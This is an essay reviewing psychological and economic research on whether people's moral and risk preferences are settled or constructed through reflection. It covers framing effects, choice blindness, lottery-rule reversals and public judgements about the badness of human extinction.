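The repetition studies do count against the strong version of the construction view, on which people have no priorities until they answer. If people made up their priorities from scratch each time, they would not choose the same patient in 99 percent of showings when the facts were reordered, or be so consistent on the hard pairs. Memory may have helped a little, but each session mixed the repeated pairs in with dozens of others.

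### Changing the order or the wording

A person might give the same answer every week only because the question is asked in the same form each time. Psychologists therefore also vary features of a moral question that ought not to matter, and call the resulting changes in people's answers framing effects.

An early study, *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996), found that both wording and order could change people's answers to dilemmas. People agreed more readily with diverting a trolley when the question described it as saving five people than when it described it as killing one. The order of the dilemmas affected answers in one series but had no major effect in two others.

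In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman published a study comparing philosophers with academics in other fields and people outside universities. They presented pairs of moral cases to participants in different orders. In one pair, someone saves others either by taking a vest from a person or by failing to give that person one. Participants judged whether the act and the omission were morally equivalent. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) reports the results by group.

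| Group | Judged them equivalent, act first | Judged them equivalent, omission first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 44% | 33% | 11 points |
| Academics in other fields | 42% | 23% | 19 points |
| Philosophers | 38% | 25% | 13 points |
| Ethicists with a PhD | 38% | 17% | 21 points |

The ethicists showed no significant effect on a similar pair about oxygen, so the table does not prove that ethicists are more susceptible than everyone else, though they were clearly susceptible to some degree.

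The order of the cases also affected which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. Sixty-two percent of those who saw the side-effect cases first agreed that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect, compared with 46 percent of those who saw the cases of killing as a means first. The committee member adopted a similar principle after thinking about the trolley. The order effect is a difficulty for anyone who uses principles to correct unreliable judgements about cases, because those judgements seem to have influenced the principle.

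In a follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) report that order and wording still affected the judgements of philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues in question. The same was true of those who said they had a stable opinion before taking part. A person's assurance that her view is settled is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even when she has studied the question for years.

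The way people are asked to answer can affect their moral judgements as much as what they read. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) finds that these judgements can fully reverse from one task to another, both within individuals and between groups, much as people may choose one bet but put a higher price on another. It concludes that people at least sometimes construct moral judgements in the moment, as they do consumer preferences.

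Some differences that researchers have called framing effects may be reasonable. In several experiments, the person facing the dilemma was either "you" or a stranger called John or Jim. Demaree-Cotton points out that people know a lot about their own motives and abilities, and that such facts can be morally relevant. Different answers to differently worded questions may also be reasonable. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked people to judge 15 cases using "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Someone could consistently think an act wrong but not blameworthy, for instance if the agent was terrified.

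### How large the effects are

Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. Demaree-Cotton replied that what matters is how likely a person is to answer differently when only the frame changes, so showing that such effects exist isn't enough.

To estimate this, she took the difference between the groups in each experiment. In one, a man lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. Participants rated how bad this was if the buyer was a friend and how bad it was if the buyer was a stranger. When the stranger case came first, 88 percent thought it worse to deceive a friend, compared with 66 percent when the friend case came first. She therefore puts the chance that a participant would have answered differently in the other order at 22 percent. Across the significant effects she collected, the average was about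 20 percent, so about 80 percent of judgements would have been the same under either frame. She thinks this may well be reliable enough.

Demaree-Cotton's average of 20 percent may be too high, because it leaves out comparisons that found no significant effect and because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments on moral framing with nearly 50,000 participants. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. If a question divides people evenly under one frame and opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 would move about 19 people in 100 to the other side, which is very close to her figure. An effect of 0.22 would move about 9.

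But her method can also make the number too low, because it counts only the net change. Suppose 60 people in 100 call an act wrong under one frame and 40 do under another. That 20-point difference could arise because 20 people changed their answer in the same direction, or because 30 changed one way and 10 the other. In the second case, 40 judgements would depend on the frame, twice as many as in the first.

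Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that experiments with separate groups can't accurately estimate framing effects. They tested four kinds of framing effect by giving the same people both versions, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. This design still needs a comparison with people who see the same version twice, because about 14 percent of people reverse a judgement within a week even when the question doesn't change. Some of those who answer differently under two frames would therefore have done so under one.

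Rehren also disagrees with Demaree-Cotton about how much error is acceptable. He argues that nobody would accept scientific judgements that were unreliable 10 or 20 percent of the time, and that moral mistakes often do more harm. If 20 thermometers in a box of 100 are faulty and nobody knows which, it would be unwise to trust the first one picked. This seems right if a lot depends on a single answer. A person who can check her answer against others, or wait a week and ask herself again, has less to worry about.

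Their dispute is about whether people's moral judgements are likely to be true. When someone gives two conflicting answers, at least one must be false, but neither has to misrepresent what she values. An irrelevant frame can push her away from a view she already holds, or it can supply an answer where her values leave the question open.

The pattern of results across cases is more informative than the average. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online review of these experiments, finds that the order of cases probably affects judgements about marginal cases, while answers to some other cases stay steady whatever comes before them. It also reports that an earlier case can make people stricter about a later one, but not more lenient. It finds no good support for the better-known claim that disgusting smells or clean hands change moral judgements.

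Judgements about the footbridge case held up better against reordering and repetition than judgements about the switch case or one like it. In one experiment that Demaree-Cotton cites, 94 percent of people accepted diverting the trolley if they considered that case first, but only 78 percent did after considering the footbridge. Acceptance of pushing the man hardly changed, at 46 percent in one order and 48 percent in the other. In Rehren's study, people asked again also reversed themselves less often about the footbridge than about the gas, which resembles the switch case. This would happen if many people's values settle whether to push the man but leave the switch more open. It would also happen if people had exact values on both but felt much more strongly about the footbridge.

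The philosopher Joshua Knobe argued in 2021 that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across both demographic groups and situations. Framing effects are modest after correction, which fits his view well. But much of the evidence for this kind of stability compares how groups answer, and a group's overall answers can be more stable than those of its individual members. In one of the hard kidney pairs, 53 percent of all choices went to the same patient. People departed from their usual choice about one time in seven, but that share could still have been identical in every session if those who switched towards the patient balanced those who switched away.

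## Whether reflection uncovers an answer or produces one

People in the kidney experiments usually answered within about fifteen seconds. Suppose the committee member instead spends an evening thinking about patients A and B, reads what doctors and ethicists have written about waiting lists, and becomes sure that B should have the kidney. She may have discovered what her values already implied, or her thinking may have produced a view that nothing about her had settled beforehand.

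If reflection uncovers an answer, she should favour B whether she reads first about dependants or about waiting times, and she should still favour B next month. If reflection produces the answer, reading in a different order could have led her to favour A just as confidently.

How long an answer lasts is limited evidence of whether reflection uncovered or produced it. An answer that fades within days probably wasn't a discovery about the person's values. But an answer produced by reflection can also last, because the person may remember what they decided and stick to it.

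### Deciding makes a preference stronger for a while

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students to imagine looking for a job in marketing. The students rated features such as a private office or a long commute, and later chose between two offers. A store called Splendor offered a private office and a short commute, while its rival offered better pay and more holiday. Half the students were told that Splendor was in a lively part of town and the rival in a dull industrial area, and the locations were swapped for the other half.

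When Splendor had the good location, 92 percent of students chose it, and when the rival had it, 72 percent chose the rival. The students then rated the other features again, and their ratings had moved to fit their choice. Those who chose Splendor rated its features higher than before and its rival's lower. The neighbourhood doesn't affect how pleasant a short commute is or how useful a higher salary would be, so it is hard to see the new ratings as a discovery of what the students had wanted all along.

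The students might only have been justifying a decision they had already made. To check, the researchers told another 80 students to put off deciding because one of the companies might be sold. Among students who later chose the better-paid job, the ratings had shifted before they committed. Among those who chose Splendor, the shift was clear only afterwards. So at least some of the change happened while people were still making up their minds.

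Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, tested how long these shifts last. In one experiment, 28 students rated the features before choosing, just after choosing and a week later. By then, their desirability ratings had returned to about where they started. In the other experiment, 82 students made two job choices each, and the shifts had faded within 15 minutes in three of the four groups. Simon and colleagues had no clear explanation for the exception, the students who took the better-paid job in the first choice.

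The students had also rated how important each kind of feature was, from 0 to 8, and it is less clear that the shift in these ratings faded. The average importance of the features that counted against the chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.57 when students made the choice, and was 4.75 a week later. These ratings are closer to the committee member's problem, since she is unsure how much each consideration should count. But 28 students are too few to show whether such changes usually last.

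On average, the students' first ratings already favoured the job they later chose, and deciding strengthened that preference without reversing it. The committee member might therefore lean slightly towards B on Monday, feel certain after an evening's thought, and lean only slightly towards B again a week later. Her values may have favoured B throughout, but her certainty would be a poor guide to how strongly they did.

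These jobs were imaginary, and the students had no reason to think about them again. Simon and colleagues suggest that the shifts may last longer when people keep returning to a decision or when the features are new to them. Both conditions could apply to someone deciding about a kidney for the first time.

### Showing people that their choices conflict

Reflection often starts when someone notices that two of her answers conflict. Economists have studied this mostly with gambles, where they can say exactly which answers conflict. In the best-known example, from the French economist Maurice Allais, a person makes two choices, each between a safer option and a riskier one, with payoffs that depend on which of 100 numbered tickets she draws.

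| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option she picks. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed that people should ignore outcomes like these, a rule he called the sure-thing principle. Without those tickets the two choices are identical, so anyone who follows the principle will pick the safe option both times or the risky option both times. But many people take the certain million in the first choice and the risk in the second, and Allais thought this was reasonable.

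Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount that Savage broke his own principle when he first saw the problem, then convinced himself that he had made an error. He accepted that in one sense preferences can't be mistaken, because they are subjective, but thought that in a subtler sense they can. Perhaps he had discovered what he really preferred, but he also had an unusually strong reason to change his first answer, because it contradicted a theory he had written.

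Slovic and Tversky gave the problem to 29 people in 1974, with imaginary money. After choosing, each person read an argument for the position they had not taken and chose again. The most common response was still to break the principle.

Economists later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. At first, 87 people followed the principle and 60 broke it. The 87 then read Allais's defence of breaking it, and 33 of them switched. The 60 read Savage's argument for following it, and 32 of them switched. Although 65 people had switched, the number following the principle barely changed, from 87 to 86.

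Some of those people would probably have switched without reading anything, and no comparison group repeated the choices without reading an argument. But of the 33 people who stopped following the principle, 31 moved to the pattern Allais had defended and two to the opposite one, which suggests that the argument had an effect. The experiment can't show whether the same person would have followed Savage after reading one page and Allais after reading the other, because each person read only the argument against their own choices.

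In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found more support for the idea that people have commitments to uncover. They first offered people rules that could make some of their choices for them, with real money at stake. One was transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets A rather than C. People accepted sensible rules like this about 85 percent of the time, but accepted absurd opposites, such as a rule that would give them C instead, only about 10 percent of the time.

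People then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 percent and left the conflict in place in 37 percent.

Nielsen and Rehbeck regard the 47 percent as mistakes by people's own standards. This is a fair reading, since people had accepted the rules before they made the choices. But people may also change their choices just to be consistent with what they have already said. In an online version with 500 people, the researchers tested independence, a rule closely related to the sure-thing principle. When people's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 31 percent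 of cases, whether the rule was independence or its absurd opposite. The people who accepted the opposite rule are unlikely to have uncovered a deep commitment to something that makes no sense, though some of them had probably misunderstood it.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory results one rule at a time. They found clear evidence for only two of the six rules that people revised their choices more readily to follow a sensible rule than to follow its opposite. One was transitivity, and the other was that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues think people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated rules, even when someone points it out. If so,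 people who leave a choice unchanged have not always decided that they agree with it.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and got nearly the opposite result. They left out the absurd rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look more attractive, and let everyone reconsider all their choices. They also used lotteries that gave people a possible reason to break a rule. In one pair, the first lottery gave at least as good a chance as the second of winning any given amount or more, but on a fifth of the tickets it paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who would hate to miss out on that €30 might knowingly choose the second lottery, even though it was worse.

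Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept it and ended up rejecting the rule. About 70 percent of the violations they could classify were intentional. This was true of most classified violations of transitivity too, even though people in the earlier experiment had restored transitivity in two-thirds of conflicts.

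These experiments gave people different things to consider when they revisited their choices. Slovic and Tversky gave people an argument for the option they had rejected, while Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them a general rule they had already accepted. Herweg and colleagues used lotteries in which breaking a rule could spare people some regret. The results fit the view that the conclusion people reach depends on how they reflect, but they don't establish it, because the experiments also differed in their lotteries, participants and definitions of a mistake.

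### Arguments about moral questions

When people choose between gambles, researchers can check their choices against agreed rules. On moral questions, which lack such rules, researchers have mostly given people arguments or cases and observed whether their judgements change.

In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene told participants about a brother and sister who have consensual sex. Some participants then read a strong argument that this was acceptable, and others read a weak one. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only when the researchers made people wait before answering. We would expect this if people were weighing the argument rather than just reacting to it. In another experiment, people made more utilitarian judgments about dilemmas after doing puzzles designed to make them reflect, although later researchers have had trouble reproducing this.

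Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel (2015) found that a single case could weaken people's belief in a general principle. Participants strongly agreed with a principle about saving the most lives, then considered a dilemma in which nearly everyone thought it wrong to do what would save the most lives. Afterwards they agreed with the principle less, and still did several hours later.

The participants may have discovered that they had never believed the principle without exceptions. But like the committee member with her trolley cases, they could have given up their judgement about the dilemma instead. The experiment doesn't show that their earlier values required one revision rather than the other. A few hours is also a short time, given that the job ratings took up to a week to return to normal.

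Other studies found that moral judgements change very little. Matthew Stanley and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide what to do in moral dilemmas, then gave them reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. People who read only opposing reasons changed their decisions more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Most people kept their first decision whatever they read, and that decision predicted the final one much better than the reasons did.

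This seems to support settled values, but people also rated the reasons for their own side as better. Someone with a settled value might reasonably do that, but so might someone who had picked a side almost at random a minute earlier and was now interpreting everything in its favour, much as the students came to like the features of the job they were choosing. Stanley's results can't separate these explanations, because people always saw the reasons after they had decided.

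Markus Kneer and colleagues (2021) tested whether encouraging people to think carefully changes their judgements about philosophical cases. In five studies with more than 1,800 participants, careful reflection led to much the same judgements as the usual way of asking. This counts against the idea that quick answers are shallow and reflection corrects them. But the studies covered philosophical cases in general, so they bear on hard moral choices only indirectly, and they compared groups, which can hide changes in individuals. A few minutes of encouragement is also much less than the months of argument that philosophers associate with reflective equilibrium.

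### Defending an answer one did not give

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to test how well people know their own moral opinions. They asked 160 people to agree or disagree with moral statements on a paper survey, including one about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale. As people turned the page, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

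The researchers then asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a person's reasons as a record of how she reached her answer. These people could not have been remembering why they gave the reversed answer, because they had never given it. When the committee member explains why she chose B, she may likewise be building a good case for B as she speaks. Her explanation could be sincere and well argued whether she uncovered her view, produced it or misread the form.

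Choice blindness doesn't show that people had no opinions. Some participants noticed the changes, and others may have assumed that they had misread the statement the first time. Someone who finds both sides of a question persuasive can also defend either one honestly. The committee member could argue well for A because she cares about waiting time. But she would presumably notice if a form recorded her as wanting to allocate kidneys by race.

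Stanley's participants kept their decisions after reading good reasons against them, yet many of Hall's participants defended the opposite of their own answers. One explanation is that people defend whatever view they think they hold. If so, resistance to argument is weak evidence that a view was settled before the person first stated it.

Strandberg and other colleagues later used the same kind of trick on political opinions, in two experiments published in 2018. People's opinions shifted towards the false answers, and part of the shift remained a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had been asked to give reasons for the false answers. This is probably the clearest evidence that reasoning can help to produce a view, since the researchers had chosen the answers. It also confirms that a view can last for days even if people didn't hold it beforehand. Still, inventing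 reasons for one side is a poor form of reflection, and the results might have been different if people had also looked for reasons against the false answers.

### Reasoning aloud and talking to a chatbot

Interviews show more of the thinking behind an answer than surveys do. Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people about kidney allocation, and four changed an opinion during the interviews. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of the four changed their minds about whether dependants mattered. Six of the twenty expressed uncertainty about their judgements.

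Many participants thought that giving each fact a weight and adding up the results best described how they decided. But when interviewers followed up, these participants could only say which facts mattered more, not how much more. One said waiting time counted for more in one pair of patients than in another because the patients in that pair were more alike in other respects. Another decided the advantages and disadvantages in a difficult pair cancelled out, and so chose the patient who had waited longer.

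These people seem to have found it fairly easy to say what they cared about and roughly in what order. They had much more trouble with the exact trade-offs, and some needed an extra rule to reach an answer. That fits the view that reflection uncovers some of a person's values and produces the rest. But an exact trade-off could exist even if no one can state it, as epistemicists would point out. The interviewers also spoke to each person only once.

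In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a chatbot that helps people reflect before it tries to predict their judgements. Twenty-one students used it to define "respectful" behaviour for a character in a simple farming game, where players pick apples from orchards that belong to different characters. The students commented on examples of the character's behaviour. The chatbot then guessed which features they were basing their judgements on, suggested others, and asked whether these mattered to them. Another nine students did the same with dilemmas about whom a driverless car should hit.

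Afterwards the students judged 50 new scenarios. In the farming game, the system predicted their judgements with 68 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective dialogue. In the car dilemmas, the figures were 65 and 53 percent. The farming figures adjust for one answer being more common than the other. Blair and colleagues conclude that structured reflection helps people express their preferences.

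That may be right, but it doesn't mean the students had those preferences beforehand. They judged the scenarios after the dialogue, so any view they formed during it would have affected their judgements too. Several students in the farming study revised their definition of respect after the chatbot suggested features they hadn't thought of, while at least one considered the suggestions and kept the original definition. A suggestion might have reminded a student of something she already cared about, such as not trespassing, or led her to start caring about it. The system would have predicted her judgements equally well either way.

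It would help to change the experiment slightly so that the chatbot suggests different features to different students at random. If students' definitions tended to follow whichever suggestions they received, the dialogue would be producing at least part of what it recorded. Having students judge some scenarios before the dialogue would also help show whether it changed their judgements or only helped them explain those judgements.

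### Having the same people reflect more than once

The best test would be to run a small version of the repeated reflection that Gloor imagined, in which the same people consider the same question independently and by different routes. No published experiment seems to have done this. Rehren asked people about the same dilemmas three times but didn't guide them through any reflection in between, and Blair and colleagues guided people's reflection but held only one session.

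Suppose 100 people each spend a day on the kidney decision and do so again six months later. They read the same arguments both times. Half start with the case for A the first time and the case for B the second, and the other half do the reverse.

In a hypothetical study, 100 people reflect twice on whether to favour patient A or patient B. Half read about A first, and everyone gets the reverse order the second time. If reflection only uncovers settled values, 50 people might favour A both times and 50 might favour B both times. If the starting point determines the outcome, everyone might favour whichever patient they read about first, and all 100 would switch. Each session would end with 50 people on each side in both cases, so even a very large study in which people reflected only once could fail to tell them apart.

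A real result would probably be somewhere in between. Suppose 70 people reach the same conclusion twice and 30 switch. If the switches are random slips, about 15 of the 30 should have sided both times with whichever patient they read about first, and the other 15 with whichever they read about last. If 28 of them sided with the first patient both times, the order of reading almost certainly made the difference. Repeating a quick survey couldn't show this, whereas here the researchers would have chosen each person's reading order and could check whether the answers followed it.

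The experiment would also need to let people conclude that nothing settles the choice, since someone who is undecided both times has reached a stable conclusion. The researchers would have to vary the layout of the form too.

Memory is the hardest problem. A person who remembers choosing B in March may choose B in September to be consistent, or because she sees no point in rethinking the question. Researchers could wait longer, or use new patients who pose the same trade-off, but neither would undo her earlier thinking about waiting lists. Her second reflection would start partly from the results of the first, which would tend to make her conclusions agree. Agreement would therefore be weaker evidence that reflection uncovers an answer than frequent, order-dependent switching would be that it produces one.

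## Whether people hold firm judgements about catastrophe

In the kidney experiments, people almost never changed their answer when one patient had a clearly better claim. Catastrophes look like clear cases too, since hardly anyone wants millions to die. Human extinction is a good test because researchers have measured both where people rank it among other outcomes and how much worse they think it is.

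### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought going from 99 percent dead to everyone dead was a greater loss than going from peace to 99 percent dead, because only extinction would end humanity's future. He predicted that most people would disagree.

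Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this prediction with slightly different outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80 percent to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. People first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or the one between 80 percent and everyone dying.

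Ranking the outcomes is much easier than comparing the steps. Suppose the committee member counts the death of each 1 percent of the population as one unit of badness, and the loss of humanity's future as another F units. Killing 80 percent of people then has a badness of 80, and killing everyone has a badness of 100 + F. The step to extinction is worth 20 + F, so it is greater than the step before it only if F is more than 60. But she will rank extinction last as long as F is above −20, so she needs only a very rough idea of what humanity's future is worth. (If F is negative, she thinks it would be better if there were no future people.)

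Of the 257 British people who saw the plain version, 83 percent ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Only 23 percent of that 83 percent thought the step from a catastrophe to extinction was greater than the step from no catastrophe to a catastrophe, so Parfit's prediction was right.

Other groups saw different versions. One reminded people that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed 80 percent of people and go on to a long future, but could not recover from extinction. Another described that future as better than today "in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression. Two more tested whether people were focusing on the victims. In one, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and in the other it killed zebras. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

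| Version | Expected ranking, Britain | Step to extinction greater, Britain | Expected ranking, US | Step to extinction greater, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83% | 23% | 88% | 19% |
| Reminder of the long term | 78% | 50% | 83% | 39% |
| Excellent future | 87% | 77% | 90% | 67% |
| Sterilisation | 83% | 47% | 92% | 29% |
| Zebras | 90% | 44% | 92% | 35% |

(The percentages for the step to extinction cover only people who gave the expected ranking.)

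The ranking was much the same in every version, but the share who thought the step to extinction was greater varied between 19 and 77 percent. Some of this variation is consistent with steady values, because the description of an excellent future gave people new facts. Someone with steady values should think extinction worse if it would destroy something better.

The reminder is closer to a framing effect, since people presumably already knew that nobody can rebuild after everyone has died. It still moved the result by 27 points in Britain and 21 in the United States, at least as much as the average shift of about 20 points that Demaree-Cotton calculated for moral judgements in general. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post about the research, Schubert suggests that views on how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable, partly because most people haven't thought much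 about it.

### Whether reflection would settle the size

Schubert and colleagues suspect that more people would agree with Parfit if they thought carefully. In both countries, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to think the step to extinction was greater. The paper gives odds ratios of 1.6 for Britain and 1.2 for the United States. The British figure is probably a misprint for 1.16, which is about e^0.15, because the coefficient printed beside it is 0.15. An odds ratio of 1.2 would raise a 23 percent chance of agreeing with Parfit to only about 27 percent. These results also compare different people, so they can't show how longer reflection would affect the same person.

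People who had made preventing extinction their main cause gave very different answers. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 86 percent thought the step to extinction was greater even in the plain version, and 95 percent did when the future was excellent. This comparison included only 65 people, so the difference between 86 and 95 percent could easily be chance. These people had probably thought about extinction far more than most, but they may have taken up the cause because they already agreed with Parfit.

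Oxford students were the exception on the ranking. Only 66 percent gave the expected order in the plain version, compared with 85 percent in the version that described an excellent future. With nearly a hundred students in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the description of the future can change the ranking too. Some students may have thought that surviving a catastrophe would be worse than extinction.

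### How bad and how urgent

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked more directly whether extinction within the next century would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 percent said it would be bad, 7 to 9 percent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Most of the Americans questioned about their assumptions had imagined a catastrophe with great suffering, but on average people thought even a painless extinction would be bad.

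A sizeable minority therefore doesn't call extinction bad, and those who do may still see some merit in reasons against that view. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023), in *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, asked about 400 people to rate reasons for each view from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Participants gave an average rating of 5.6 to the statement that extinction would be bad because we would have failed in our duty to future generations. They gave an average of 3.9, just below the midpoint of 4, to the statement that it would be good or neutral because it would stop humans from further destroying the natural environment.

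People's answers about how urgent it is to prevent extinction were much less consistent. In one of the American samples, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be the highest priority of governments and society. The same people gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the likelihood of extinction, and a median of 30 percent for how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. Seventy-one percent of the sample set this threshold above their own estimate, which implies that preventing extinction should not be the top priority. Since 63 and 71 add up to 134, at least a third of the sample must have contradicted themselves. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

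Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower the threshold. In an experiment, they asked 1,000 Americans how likely a risk of human extinction would have to be to deserve top priority. Some people first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Considering the city beforehand lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent.

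All participants also compared extinction with five other issues on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise preventing extinction). The average was 0.64 for people who had considered the city and 0.54 for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the threshold had been based on a considered view of how much was at stake, halving it should have made preventing extinction seem more urgent.

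The threshold may be little more than a number that seemed reasonable at the time, like the prices people put on a keyboard. Using percentages may also have influenced it. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When people from the same sample filled in the blank in "1 in X", after seeing examples that included some very rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million.

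The city question didn't move the priority scores, but this doesn't show that the scores were firm. In a further experiment, Coleman and colleagues taught people to multiply the likelihood of an event by its stakes, and this didn't change the scores either. However, the untrained group in that experiment averaged −0.68, compared with +0.54 for the group that skipped the city question in the earlier one. Both groups were Americans recruited through the same website about two months apart, but the questionnaires differed in several ways, such as whether people estimated the risk of extinction before or after setting priorities. One or more of these differences may have affected the scores more than either intervention did.

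### A firm ranking and an uncertain size

People seem to hold firmly that extinction is worse than a catastrophe with survivors, which is worse than no catastrophe. Their judgements about how much worse are far less firm. We would expect this if people's values are only partly settled. Extinction both kills more people and ends humanity's future, so someone who cares about either can rank it as the worst outcome without weighing one against the other. To compare the size of the two differences, she has to decide how much the future counts.

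Suppose the committee member's values allow F to be anything between 10 and 500. Extinction is the worst outcome on every admissible completion of her values, so it is determinately worst. But the completions differ on which step is greater, because F is below 60 on some and above 60 on others. A reminder about the long term might lead her to answer from the upper part of her range. But as with the kidney choices, someone with an exact value for F could give the same answers if she had forgotten about the future the first time.

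These experiments compared groups, which usually reveals little about individuals, but when nearly everyone gives the same answer, individuals can't be changing their answers very often. If 83 percent give the expected ranking and each person's answers on different occasions are independent, at most 28 percent (2 × 0.83 × 0.17) would switch into or out of that ranking on a second occasion. The true figure would be lower if some people were more consistent than others. For the British group that saw the reminder and then divided evenly over the steps, the limit is 50 percent, the same as if everyone answered at random. The group results are therefore some evidence that individuals' rankings are stable, but hardly any evidence that their judgements of size are.

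All these questions were also hypothetical. Nobody had to give anything up to prevent extinction, and probably few people had any practice comparing the deaths of 80 percent of humanity with the deaths of everyone.

### Asking the same people more than once

No published study seems to have put Parfit's comparison to the same people twice. But Syropoulos and colleagues asked 903 people to rate their concern for future generations 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 years ahead, in random order. First ratings were about the same whichever date people saw first. But people who began with a near date gave lower ratings to later dates, while those who began with a distant date rated all four roughly equally.

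So people clearly expressed concern for future generations, but whether that concern faded for more distant generations depended on where they started, just as the starting number affected the prices people set for hearing unpleasant noises.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the same 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60 percent bracket to the 60–80 percent bracket, though 61 percent of people stayed in the same bracket. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority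 rose only from 93 to 96 percent, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent.

Here too, people's views changed less in direction than in strength. But the audience had chosen to attend, and 93 percent already agreed, so there was little room for change. The probability is also an estimate of what will happen, not of how bad it would be, and people can revise an estimate after an hour of argument without having unstable views.

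Climate change, which most people don't expect to end humanity, provides a better test of stability. Hilbig (2024), in *Judgments and beliefs about climate change*, gave 277 Germans the same questionnaire twice, a year apart. It included statements about how severe the threat was, such as one on whether humans could easily adapt to more than 4°C of warming. The correlation between the two years was above 0.9 after a correction for measurement error that had a similar purpose to Achen's. Guessing is unlikely to explain this, because answers to different statements were also highly consistent with each other within each survey. People can evidently hold steady beliefs about a large threat. These were mostly beliefs about facts, though, and Hilbig didn't ask how much anyone would sacrifice to prevent the damage.

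### Catastrophes with survivors

In a well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. When the options were worded in terms of lives saved, 72 percent of people chose the certain programme, but 78 percent chose the gamble when the same options were worded in terms of deaths.

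Everyone presumably agrees that 600 deaths are worse than 400. But someone who goes by the average outcome should choose the certain programme only if she thinks 400 deaths are less than two-thirds as bad as 600. As with Parfit's outcomes, people can easily rank the two, but the wording affects their judgement of how much worse one is. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, report a later version by James Druckman, in which 68 percent chose the certain programme when the question mentioned only lives saved, 23 percent when it mentioned only deaths, and 43 percent when it mentioned both.

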